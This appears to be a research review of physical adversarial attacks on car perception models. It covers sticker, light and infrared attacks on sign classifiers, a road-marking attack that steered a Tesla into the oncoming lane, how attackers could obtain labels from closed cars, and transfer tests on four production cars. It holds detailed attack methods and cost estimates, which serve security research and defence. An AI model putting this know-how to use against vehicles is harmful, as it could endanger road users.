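The first stage uses most of the queries. Ranking 500 squares, for example, would take 50,000. But the simulated views also give the attacker a substitute for a confidence score, because removing a few pixels rarely changes the label of a single image but might lower a count across 100 views from 86 to 83.

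The table compares GRAPHITE with simpler methods that Feng and colleagues tried while developing it, all on the same classifier. The 90 pairs come from ten varied signs, and the 1,806 are all possible pairs of the 43 German sign classes (43 × 42). Every attack is targeted. The second and third rows show averages over the 81 pairs on which the method succeeded.

| Method | Pairs tested | Simulated views fooled | Share of picture covered | Queries per pair |
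|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, ignoring views | 90 | 1.5% | 24% | 920,000 |
| OPT with simulated views | 90 | 80.0% | 59% | 1,959,000 |
| Boosting, with gradient-based pixel removal | 90 | 97.9% | 97% | 5,500 |
| GRAPHITE | 1,806 | 77.8% | 16.6% | 126,000 |
| GRAPHITE, squares in random order | 1,806 | 76.4% | 17.2% | 62,100 |
| GRAPHITE, sticker may extend past the sign | 1,806 | 86.7% | 14.4% | 149,000 |
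| GRAPHITE, random order and one view | 1,806 | 19.9% | 11.0% | 572 |

The third row shows that query counts can be misleading. An attacker can get a very reliable result with 5,500 queries by covering almost the entire picture, but that is close to replacing the sign. Making the sticker small takes more queries.

The results also vary widely around the averages. A sticker covering only 18 of 1,024 pixels turned a 30 km/h limit into an 80 km/h limit in 88% of views. The abstract claims attacks on all 1,806 pairs, but some failed completely. No simulated view of the altered yield sign was classified as a stop sign, even when the sticker covered the whole triangle. Triangular signs are hard to attack because most other signs don't fit inside them.

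The last row gives GRAPHITE's most quotable figure, an average of 566 queries for 92.2% of pairs. Feng and colleagues counted a pair if its sticker fooled the model in more than 0% of the simulated views, so one view was enough. They fairly present this as a risk that arises "in just the right conditions", but an attacker who wants a sticker that works as a car approaches should expect to need tens of thousands of queries. These queries are image files sent straight to the model. If each one instead required a five-minute drive past a printed sign, 126,000 queries would take more than 14 months.

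### Stickers on a real stop sign

Feng and colleagues printed two of their stickers and put them on a full-size American stop sign. One was meant to make the model classify the sign as a 30 km/h limit, the other as a pedestrian crossing. They photographed each sticker from 14 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side, in three kinds of light: outdoors, indoors with the lights on and indoors with the lights off. They took five photographs per position in each kind of light. The model classified the sign as a 30 km/h limit in 201 of 210 photographs (95.7%) and as a pedestrian crossing in 198 of 210 (94.3%). Without a sticker, it recognised the stop sign at least 95.7% of the time in each kind of light.

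They also filmed the sign while driving towards it in a private lot and checked every tenth frame. The speed-limit sticker worked in 97.5% of 40 frames and the pedestrian sticker in 82.1% of 39. So the stickers kept working while the car was moving, at least at the speeds possible in the lot.

A third sticker, whose results are in an appendix, did badly. It was meant to make the model classify the stop sign as "turn left ahead", and it had succeeded in 80% of simulated views, about as many as the pedestrian sticker. It worked in 55.7% of the indoor photographs, none of the 70 outdoor photographs and 19% of the 42 frames from the driving test. Including it lowers the overall success rate in the photographs from 95% for the other two stickers to about 76%.

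The sticker failed outdoors because it relied on a patch of pure blue, which the printer reproduced poorly and sunlight washed out. The simulation imitated changes of light by raising each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power. Pure blue contains only zeros and ones, which stay the same whatever the power, so it never faded in the simulation and the search did not penalise it. When the researchers darkened the outdoor photographs on a computer, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%. EOT protects a sticker only against changes that the attacker has simulated accurately.

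These tests also have more basic limits as evidence about cars. The target was a small academic classifier with 97.7% accuracy on its test set. A separate detector, YOLOv3, found and cropped the sign, and the researchers cropped some of the distant frames by hand. The stickers therefore only had to fool the classifier, not a detector or a tracker that combines many frames. The photographs also cover only the last 12 metres before the sign, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in less than a second.

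Feng and colleagues attacked OpenALPR, software that reads number plates and is closer to a real product than the other targets. They discarded the confidence values it returned. Printed stickers on the plate's border caused misreadings in 82.5% of 40 photographs of one plate and 67.5% of 40 photographs of another. The attack was untargeted, and the researchers could run the software as often as they liked, which put them in a much better position than an attacker standing outside a car.

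Later work on signs has often returned to known models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, for example, reports an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests, and up to 97% on the sign readers of production cars.

### Light and shadow

An attacker can also change the light that falls on a sign, which leaves nothing behind. Light patterns usually have fewer settings to adjust than a printed sticker, so the search is shorter. However, the best-documented attacks of this kind use confidence scores, so they are not label-only.

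Hsiao and colleagues shine a circle of light on the sign with a torch or a mirror. The search has to find only three numbers, two for the circle's position and one for its radius. It needs the model's scores because it follows the direction in which the model's error grows. On daytime pictures of German signs, 40 queries caused a wrong label in about half of cases, and 400 queries did so in 72% to 75%. On night-time pictures, 40 queries succeeded in 86% to 94% of cases.

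For real signs, they film the scene once with the light and once without, and train a simulator on the difference instead of using EOT. This should model a particular sign's reflection more accurately than a general formula does, but the attacker has to prepare at the site. They report success on every real sign they tested.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, use infrared light, which people can't see. They print a pattern on transparent film and put it in front of an infrared torch aimed at the sign, at a cost of less than $50. A camera without an infrared filter records the pattern, and they say that many cars have such cameras. This attack also needs scores. Its simulated views include changes of angle up to 35 degrees, signs as small as 18 × 18 pixels, motion blur and a slightly misaligned torch. Each pattern was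 limited to 2,500 queries, about a fiftieth of what GRAPHITE used. The comparison is loose, since the models and the kinds of pattern differ, but it gives some idea of how much scores reduce the number of queries needed.

Their driving test is the most demanding of those described here. They mounted a camera at the rear-view mirror and drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away. The classifier labelled a stop sign as a speed limit in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. They didn't drive faster for safety reasons. As with GRAPHITE, the target was an academic model, and the success rates are for single frames.

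The attack works poorly in bright light. The outdoor tests with a stationary camera took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. In simulations on German signs, the success rate for getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign fell from 76% in near darkness to 15% at 4,000 lux and about 1% at 5,000. Ordinary daylight is often above 10,000 lux.

Yan and Yin class earlier shadow and laser attacks on sign recognition as black-box, which could mean that the attacker sees the model's confidence scores or only its labels. Hsiao and colleagues describe these attacks as relying on heuristic searches such as particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate patterns moves towards the best one found so far. The attacks probably used scores, because the search has to rank patterns that all still fail, and labels alone can't do that. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023)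 trains an agent in advance to choose where to aim the laser, so that it doesn't need a slow search at each new scene.

An attacker who sees only labels might still manage a crude light attack. Zimmer and colleagues included a baseline that placed its infrared pattern at random, using one query and no search. In simulated near darkness, it caused a wrong label for 45% of German signs and made a detector miss 67% of signs in another dataset. At those rates, an attacker trying random patterns would often find one that works within a few queries. Random patterns would probably not be enough to produce a particular wrong label or to work from many angles. For those goals, the attacker could count how often a pattern succeeds across simulated views, as GRAPHITE does, but this would take more queries.

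## Where would an attacker get labels from a car with a closed model?

GRAPHITE sent image files directly to a classifier and got a label back for each one. A car offers outsiders no such connection, so an attacker needs another way to get the model's output. The possible sources are the dashboard, the way the car drives, the car's computer on a workbench, and a supplier's development kit or cloud service. The fastest is more than a thousand times as fast as the slowest, and only some return a label for a single frame.

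### The dashboard

An attacker could borrow or rent a car and read its dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this with four recent models from leading brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They found that the displays don't generally show what the system detects from moment to moment. For example, a new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign.

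Each approach started about 50 metres from the sign and, at 5 mph, took roughly 22 seconds. At 20 frames a second, a camera model would process about 450 frames, but the driver would see only one label for the whole approach. If that label is correct, the attacker can't tell whether the altered sign fooled the model in none of the frames or in most of them.

Reading the car's internal network instead of the display doesn't help much. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) recorded the output of a production speed-sign reader this way and saw only its final label. An altered sign led to one of four results: the correct limit, the wrong limit they wanted, no reaction, or a freeze of about a minute. They counted a freeze as a success and no reaction as a failure. An attacker running a label-only search would have to decide how to count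 such results before the first query.

The sign reader also worked only while the car was moving, so Morgulis and colleagues couldn't park the car in front of a screen to test candidate signs. Instead, they displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from several angles, and ran the photos through a different classifier. They chose signs to print from those that fooled it most reliably. They used the car's own labels only at the end, to test the finished signs.

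Dashboard labels seem to be consistent. Wang and colleagues ran every test three times and never got a mixed result. But a label-only search spends most of its queries close to the decision boundary, where a slight change in light or steering can change the label, so an attacker would probably have to repeat many passes. Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't manage 30 or more runs per test, and a search needs hundreds of different tests.

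### The car's behaviour

When a car acts on what its cameras detect, an attacker can watch how it moves instead of watching the display. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) describes a search for arrangements of ordinary roadside objects that make an automated driving system break a traffic law. The search needs no knowledge of the model, only the output of the perception software and data from the chassis. An attacker at the roadside would not have the perception output and would have to estimate the car's movements by eye.

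Braking is a poor substitute for a label, because a car may slow down for a stop sign, a pedestrian, a bend or the vehicle ahead. If the attacker misjudges a share p of the trials in an attack that averages many answers, as HopSkipJump does, the wrong answers cancel some of the right ones and the useful signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its original size. The attacker then needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries for the same accuracy, which is 2.8 times as many at p = 20% and 25 times as many at p = 40%. Errors do more damage in a binary search, because one wrong answer near the start sends the search into the wrong half.

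Some reactions are easier to read, such as whether the wipers move. Morgulis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on an electronic display in front of the car. An attacker can change the picture on a display in seconds. Reactions to road signs take longer to test because the car has to be driving.

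In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car has cameras or lidar to observe how the victim's car responds to adversarial patches. The attacker makes the patches using the weights of the victim's model or a similar one, or relies on transfer, rather than running a label-only search on the victim. The attacker never sees the model's real-time output.

### A Tesla's lane detector, queried directly

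An attacker who owns the right car can use its computer rather than just its dashboard. The best-documented case is in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2021). The paper assumes an attacker who has a car of the same model as the victim's but knows nothing in advance about its lane detector. The aim was to put markings on a road that the car would detect as a lane line but a driver would hardly notice.

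Jing and colleagues attacked a Tesla Model S with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software from 2018. They reverse-engineered the software to find where the camera image enters the lane detector and where the result comes out, so they could alter a stored camera image, run the detector on it and read the result. They considered laying markings on a road and watching the car instead, but rejected this as too laborious and error-prone.

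The detector returned a map of 640 × 416 values, with brighter pixels showing higher confidence that a lane line was there. Jing and colleagues could therefore see where the lane was detected and how confident the detection was, whereas a label-only attacker would learn at most whether the car had found a lane. In this report's terms, theirs was a score-based attack on a closed production model.

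They gave each set of markings x the score

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)

where V_lane adds up the brightness of the false lane in the output map, and V_perturb adds up the extra brightness that the markings put into the camera image. A high score means a strong false lane from faint markings. If no false lane appears, the score is zero.

Eight numbers describe the markings: the length and width of a stripe, its distance ahead of the camera and to the side, its added brightness, its angle, the number of stripes and the gap between them. The main experiments used a single straight stripe, so the researchers had to search only five numbers, compared with the 150,528 dimensions of an ordinary research image. Most of the numbers are lengths in centimetres, so the researchers could reproduce the best digital stripe directly with tape on the ground.

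They compared five search methods, each with 30 candidate stripes over 30 rounds. Particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores. Each candidate, or particle, moves by a step of

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

Here x is the particle's current position, v is its last step, p is the best position it has found so far, and g is the best position any particle has found. The weights w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. Each particle therefore moves partly in the direction of its last step and partly towards its own best position and the group's.

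In a separate comparison, the stripe's width, length and distance could be adjusted. The swarm reached a score of 449.70 after 87 runs of the lane detector. A simpler method, which started with a large stripe and improved the three numbers one after another, took 1,262 runs to reach 369.09. It did worse because it never adjusted them together.

The search produced a false lane on all five camera images tested. The scores ranged from 107.64 on a dirty road surface to 579.11 on a clean, bright one. The best stripes were 1 to 5 cm wide and about a metre long, and they brightened the image by only 7 to 28 steps out of 255.

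The researchers put white stickers 1 cm wide on a real road surface and drove towards them from 15 metres away. The detector detected a false lane in both bright and dark conditions, most strongly when the stickers ran straight ahead. In the last test, they put stickers at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop, and let the car steer itself at just over 40 km/h. It followed the false lane and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane.

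Jing and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the road test, so it has no success rate. They argue that a driver couldn't have reacted in time, because the car needed only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways. That figure fits a car that turns by 30 degrees instantly and then drives in a straight line. A real swerve builds up gradually, so the driver would probably have had somewhat longer. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, replied that drivers must pay full attention while the car steers itself, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

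Labels alone might have been enough to find a working stripe. An attacker who knows only whether a lane appeared can still search for the faintest stripe that produces one, which is the kind of problem the Boundary Attack solves. With five numbers to adjust, the search could plausibly take hundreds of queries. But the attacker wouldn't know how strong the false lane was, and so would have less idea which stripes that worked in a stored image would also work on a real road.

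### Newer car computers

Nobody seems to have published a query attack of this kind on a newer closed production system. The closest later experiment is in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), which added patches to the camera frames of a driver-assistance device in a 2020 Lexus. The device ran 20 perception cycles a second, which gives an idea of how fast a car computer can return outputs. But it ran openpilot, whose code is public, so an attacker wouldn't need to treat it as closed.

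Studies from 2026 mostly don't use queries. The attacker in *AD$^2$* can't query the target and may only use surrogate models or ready-made manipulations. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), which puts a fixed pattern on a vehicle so that a following car misjudges the vehicle's movement, assumes either full access to the victim's model or transfer from a surrogate. These assumptions are research choices and don't prove that querying a newer car is impossible.

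Security researchers have broken into newer Tesla computers for other reasons. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of a talk at the German hackers' association's annual congress, the speakers gained full control of Autopilot's operating system by briefly disturbing the power supply. They could then extract arbitrary code, user data and cryptographic keys. They presented this partly as a way to help crash investigators, who otherwise depend on the manufacturer for such data.

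The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* reports that the three doctoral students from the Technical University of Berlin spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer. Notebookcheck puts the tools at 600 euros. Neither figure includes the students' time or skill, which are much harder to obtain than the tools.

*Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports a similar break-in on the next generation of the computer, from 2023. Tesla encrypts the model's weights there, and the decrypted weights never leave a protected part of the processor's memory. According to the talk, an intruder can still extract the key that encrypts the weights, although the chip's own root key appears to be safe.

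Kühnapfel and colleagues write that such access lets outsiders look for vulnerabilities, including adversarial attacks, but they don't describe an adversarial attack. They also warn that outsiders are losing the opportunity to do this kind of analysis.

An attacker who can decrypt the weights has a copy of the model and can use gradients, which need far fewer runs of the model than labels do. Labels are most useful to someone who can run the model but can't inspect it. Jing and colleagues were roughly in that position, because they could feed images to the lane detector but found its inner workings hard to extract and understand. An intruder would be in the same position if the car's computer protected its weights but still accepted altered images.

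We also can't infer much about other manufacturers from these break-ins. Wang and colleagues write that there is no effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign readers in general. The Tesla results don't contradict this if the emphasis is on "in general", because each project targeted a particular computer and took a lot of specialist work.

### Development kits and cloud services

A supplier's development kit would be a more convenient source if an outsider could get one, though some suppliers may deal only with carmakers. Developers need to test perception software on recorded images, so a kit would probably return boxes and labels for individual frames, perhaps with confidence scores. It could run as fast as the car's own computer.

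The bigger problem is that the kit may not contain the car's model. Jing and colleagues' Tesla used Nvidia's computing platform, but another machine with the same chips could run a different lane detector. Tesla's hardware has also changed. Kühnapfel and colleagues list a processor from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in the 2014 version, Nvidia processors in 2016 and 2017, and Tesla's own chips since 2019. A kit for one of the older chips would reveal little about the model in a new car.

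Cloud services are easier to reach and very fast, and they return a label for each picture, often with a score. But nothing suggests that cars run the general image-recognition models that researchers have attacked on these services. An attacker who designs a sticker on a cloud service is using it as a surrogate for the car's model, and the sticker may not transfer.

The same goes for a development kit with a different model. In either case, the attacker could do the long search on the fast system and use the car only for a few final tests, as Morgulis and colleagues did with their television. The attacker would then get only a handful of labels from the car.

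### How long the search would take

The table shows how much the time needed for an attack depends on the source of the labels, using two query counts from GRAPHITE. GRAPHITE used an average of 126,000 queries for a sticker that works from many views, and 566 for one that may work from only a single view. The drive-past times in the table are based on two minutes per pass, compared with five in earlier estimates, and assume a private track, a quick way to change the sign and no repeated passes. The assumed rate for a computer on a bench is ten images a second, half the rate of the openpilot device. The cloud rate is Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute.

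| Source | Is it a label for one frame? | Assumed rate | 566 queries | 126,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard or internal network | No, one filtered label per approach | One every 2 minutes | 19 hours | 4,200 hours |
| Car's behaviour | No, one reaction with several possible causes | One every 2 minutes | 19 hours | 4,200 hours |
| Car's computer on a bench | Yes, or something richer | 10 a second | 57 seconds | 3.5 hours |
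| Development kit | Probably, but perhaps from a different model | 10 a second | 57 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Cloud service | Yes, but almost certainly from a different model | 30 a second | 19 seconds | 70 minutes |

At eight hours a day, 4,200 hours is 525 days of driving past the same spot. A driver paid $20 an hour would cost $84,000. If the attacker inferred labels from the car's behaviour and misjudged one trial in five, the total would rise to roughly 11,700 hours. Nineteen hours is manageable, but it is enough only for the single-view sticker.

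The estimate of 4,200 hours may be too high. GRAPHITE tests each candidate sticker in about 100 simulated views, and a real car also sees a sticker from many views as it approaches. If one drive-past replaced 100 queries, the search would take 1,260 passes, or 42 hours. But each pass would give only one yes or no, while GRAPHITE's search relies on small changes in a count out of 100. Finding a reliable sticker would probably take between 42 and 4,200 hours, and nobody appears to have tried such a search.

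Simple shapes can also take fewer trials. Particle swarm optimisation needed only 87 runs to find a good stripe for the Tesla. If moving the tape and driving past again took ten minutes, 87 trials would take about 15 hours. But the attacker would still need the lane map to score each trial, and reading that map requires access to the computer.

Whether a label-only attack on a car is feasible depends largely on access to the hardware. An attacker with a working car computer on a bench can run even an inefficient search. Without one, finding a reliable sticker would probably take between five eight-hour days and more than a year of driving. Recent algorithms are more efficient, but the attacker still has to drive past the sign for every label. The main difficulty with bench access is getting images in and results out, which takes expertise, but the attacker has to solve this only once for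 each type of computer and software.

### When the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing

The bench estimate assumes that the search works as well on a complete system as on a bare model, which isn't a safe assumption. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier with one extra step in front of it, such as cropping, resizing or compression. When the attacker didn't know about the step, the attacks were less effective, and the change to the picture was up to seven times larger by L2 distance.

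Preprocessing hinders an attacker who doesn't know about it, because it discards information. If a system shrinks a picture from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block, it ignores about 20 of every 21 pixels. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the change over all of them, which increases the L2 distance by a factor of about the square root of 21, or 4.6. Sitawarin and colleagues measured almost exactly this increase for HopSkipJump, from 3.6 to 16.5. The attacker also wastes many queries, since two pictures that differ only in ignored pixels must get the same label.

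The table gives the average L2 distance for untargeted HopSkipJump attacks, with and without knowledge of the preprocessing. Smaller numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Preprocessing | Attacker doesn't know the step | Attacker knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | Not applicable |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
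| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, averaging neighbours (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round each value to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Two of the results in the last column are better than with no preprocessing, probably because a tiny change can move a value over a rounding threshold, and the system's rounding then makes the change bigger. In the experiments that tracked progress, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacks never caught up, even with extra queries.

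An attacker can often identify the preprocessing step by guessing and checking. In the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that get different labels but differ by only one brightness level in one pixel. Both pictures are so close to the decision boundary that almost any change reaching the model will alter a label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and changes both pictures in ways that step would erase. The guess is wrong if a label changes, and probably right if the labels stay the same through repeated trials.

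On classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models, this took an average of 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for resizing to an unknown size. When the attacker considered only common sizes, resizing took about 49 queries. At ten images a second, even 632 queries take about a minute.

How well the guess-and-check method carries over to a car depends on where the attacker inserts the image. On a bench, an attacker can replace the stored camera image, as Jing and colleagues did. The later steps should then process the same image the same way every time, so the method should work. It may be unnecessary, though, because someone who has already reverse-engineered the software can look for the resizing step in the code.

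A car's pipeline has more steps than these tests usually included, and knowing the steps helps an attacker less when there are several. With resizing alone, knowing the step cut the distance in a targeted attack from 90.5 to 19.4. With resizing, cropping and rounding to 8-bit values in sequence, knowing the steps cut it only from 122.4 to 97.9. A tracker adds another difficulty because its output for each frame depends on earlier frames. The attacker would have to reset the system between queries or, better, read the detector's output before it reaches the tracker.

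The guess-and-check method would almost certainly fail if the attacker had to show the pictures to the car's camera. No screen or printed sign can show a camera two pictures that differ by a single step in a single pixel, and sensor noise would hide the difference anyway. Sitawarin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that adding a little random noise to the input hampers all current label-only attacks, and a camera adds such noise to every frame.

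But the sevenfold loss shouldn't apply in full to a sticker either. The loss occurs when an attack relies on faint changes in details that the system throws away. A sticker like GRAPHITE's instead consists of coarse patches, designed at low resolution and tested under simulated blurring and shrinking. Morgulis and colleagues knew nothing about how their car's sign reader prepared its images, but some of their printed signs still fooled it.

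## Do attacks built on other models work on production cars?

A transfer attack needs no labels from the car. The attacker designs a sticker or poster on a surrogate model, here a sign detector they can download or train, and hopes that the car's model makes the same mistake. The design work takes about an hour or less on one graphics card. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues) reports times of 27 to 63 minutes for three such attacks. A label-only search for a reliable sticker could take from a week to more than a year of driving past a sign.

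Models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that misleads one may well mislead another. But an attack can exploit quirks of the surrogate that no other model shares. The SIB attack, named after the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, worked poorly on other models. Ma and colleagues pasted its fake stop sign into background photographs in 1,000 ways. YOLO v3, the surrogate used to build the attack, detected a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but seven other detectors averaged only 5.4%.

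Designing a pattern against several surrogates should help, because it then can't depend on the quirks of just one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with two detectors and reports that the patches also degrade detectors not used in the design.

When researchers can't see inside the target model, they often rely on transfer, which means building an attack on one model and using it on another. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, a survey (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2024), assumes that an attacker can't see inside a commercial car's model but can find an open-source one that does the same job. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that works only while a laser shines into the car's camera. The paper assumes that the attacker knows which models the car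 uses, and suggests transfer if not. But two models can do the same job and make different mistakes, so the only way to know whether an attack transfers to a production car is to test it on one.

### Tests on one system at a time

Before 2025, researchers who tried transfer attacks on production systems tested one or two systems at a time. Morgulis and colleagues used a different classifier to choose their altered speed signs, then tried these transfer attacks on a single car. In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that lengthening the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with black tape made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read 85 mph. A newer Mobileye camera didn't misread the sign. Anyone could think of adding the tape without a surrogate model, which makes the attack more worrying in one way but poor evidence about transfer.

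In *Phantom of the ADAS*, published the same year, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected pictures of people and road signs in front of a Tesla and a Mobileye 630, an add-on driver-assistance device, and the systems treated the projections as real. The attacker needs neither queries nor a surrogate model and, as Zimmer and colleagues point out, can flash the image too briefly for people to notice. A phantom isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the system correctly recognizes a picture of a speed sign but treats it as a real sign.

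Two later tests address the question more directly. Jia, Lu and colleagues designed FTE, the attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), on a known detector and reported that it also fooled an unidentified production car. Sato, Yue and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024), fooled one Tesla model with fake stop signs from an image generator, without optimising the images against any detector. Wang and colleagues learned from both teams that each had run its vehicle tests only once. One success proves that a car can be fooled, but gives little idea of how often the attack would work or whether it would fool other cars.

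### Thirty attempts on four cars

Wang and colleagues, whose observations of dashboard displays are described above, ran the first large test across several makes. They borrowed or rented four of these five cars: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, all from 2023, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

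They tested only transfer attacks, which they call the most realistic threat model because commercial sign readers are closed. The earlier claims about production cars also relied on transfer attacks, so the results are comparable. Their argument applies better to an attacker at the roadside than to a skilled team that has a car's computer, as Jing and colleagues did.

They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on more than one model:

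- **RP2** (Robust Physical Perturbations, 2018) puts stickers on part of a sign and optimises them for varied physical conditions. Yan and Yin class it as a white-box method, so an attacker needs a surrogate to use it on a closed model.
- **SIB** (2019) includes both hiding and appearing attacks. Its appearing version nests a small pattern inside a large one, so that one works close up and the other from further away.
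- **FTE** (2022) also comes in hiding and appearing versions, and had the highest reported transfer rate of the three.

None of the original teams had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Against the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%), and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor rebuilding therefore probably doesn't explain the attacks' failures on the cars.

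They made each attack with two surrogate models. YOLO v5 finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. One of the four cars read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, for a total of five sign-reading functions. With three attacks and two surrogates for each function, there were 30 combinations.

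The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with three runs per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display a stop sign before passing it, or didn't display the 25 mph limit when passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars displayed the right sign every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Surrogate used in the success |
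|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | Faster R-CNN |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | YOLO v5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | None |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) | |

Both successful attacks were on the same car's stop-sign function, and both worked in all three runs, so an attacker who picked the right sticker for that car could have relied on it. None of the six stickers worked on that car's speed-limit function or on the three other cars.

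The transfer rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work on production cars. FTE never worked, although it had the highest rate on research models, and RP2 worked despite having the lowest. Results also depended on the surrogate model. RP2 failed on the vulnerable function when the surrogate was YOLO v5, and SIB failed when it was Faster R-CNN. An attacker would have had no obvious way to know this without trying the stickers on the car.

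Three runs are too few to judge any one combination. An attack that works on 63% of runs has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without success, so most of these stickers must have had a low success rate on these cars. Thirty runs per test would have taken at least ten hours per car, long enough for the daylight to change completely.

It is less clear how far the result applies beyond the four cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that it covers at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, which looks too high. They counted every car sold by all five brands on the list, although they tested only four, and they treated one model as typical of its brand. Leaving out the untested brand lowers the estimate to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was.

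The tests also covered only hiding attacks, in daylight and at a very low speed. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study described attacks that hide signs from some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. The study's evidence on appearing attacks comes from research models, not from the four cars.

We can only partly explain why the cars did so much better than research models. Maps can't be the reason, because no map shows a sign put up on a roof for an afternoon. It is just as hard to explain why the stop-sign function was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer models take a long time to reach production. They did find one design feature that changes what an attack has to achieve.

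### When a car stores the sign

Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. If the car displayed a stop sign until it passed the spot, or a new speed limit just afterwards, it must have stored the detection. Three of the four cars did this in every run, even after 60 seconds. Object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after the camera stops detecting it.

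They call this design spatial memorization. The car stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, because one correct detection defeats it, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding sticker has to work every time, so if it works 90% of the time at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fake sign has to work only once, so if it works 10% of the time at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The fake sign is therefore more likely to succeed over the whole approach, even though the sticker's success rate in each frame is nine times as high.

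Most earlier papers reported the average share of frames fooled, which ignores this effect. Wang and colleagues propose two system-level measures instead. They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames fooled in each, fᵢ. The formulas are

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t)) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t)) for appearing attacks

where d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. The car travels v·t metres in that time, so it has d/(v·t) chances to store the sign, and each stretch contains 1/n of them. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the stretches are multiplied together.

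A sticker that hides the sign throughout the near half of the approach, but never in the far half, has a frame average of 50%. Its SysHA is zero because the car stores the sign before the sticker starts to work. A fake sign that the car detects throughout the near half, but never in the far half, has a SysAA of 100%.

Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors on stop signs at up to 30 metres. They ran the attacks against the detectors used in the original papers, about which the attacker knows everything, and against six others. The SysHA figures are averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

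| Hiding attack | Known detector, frames fooled | Known detector, SysHA | Six other detectors, frames fooled | Six other detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

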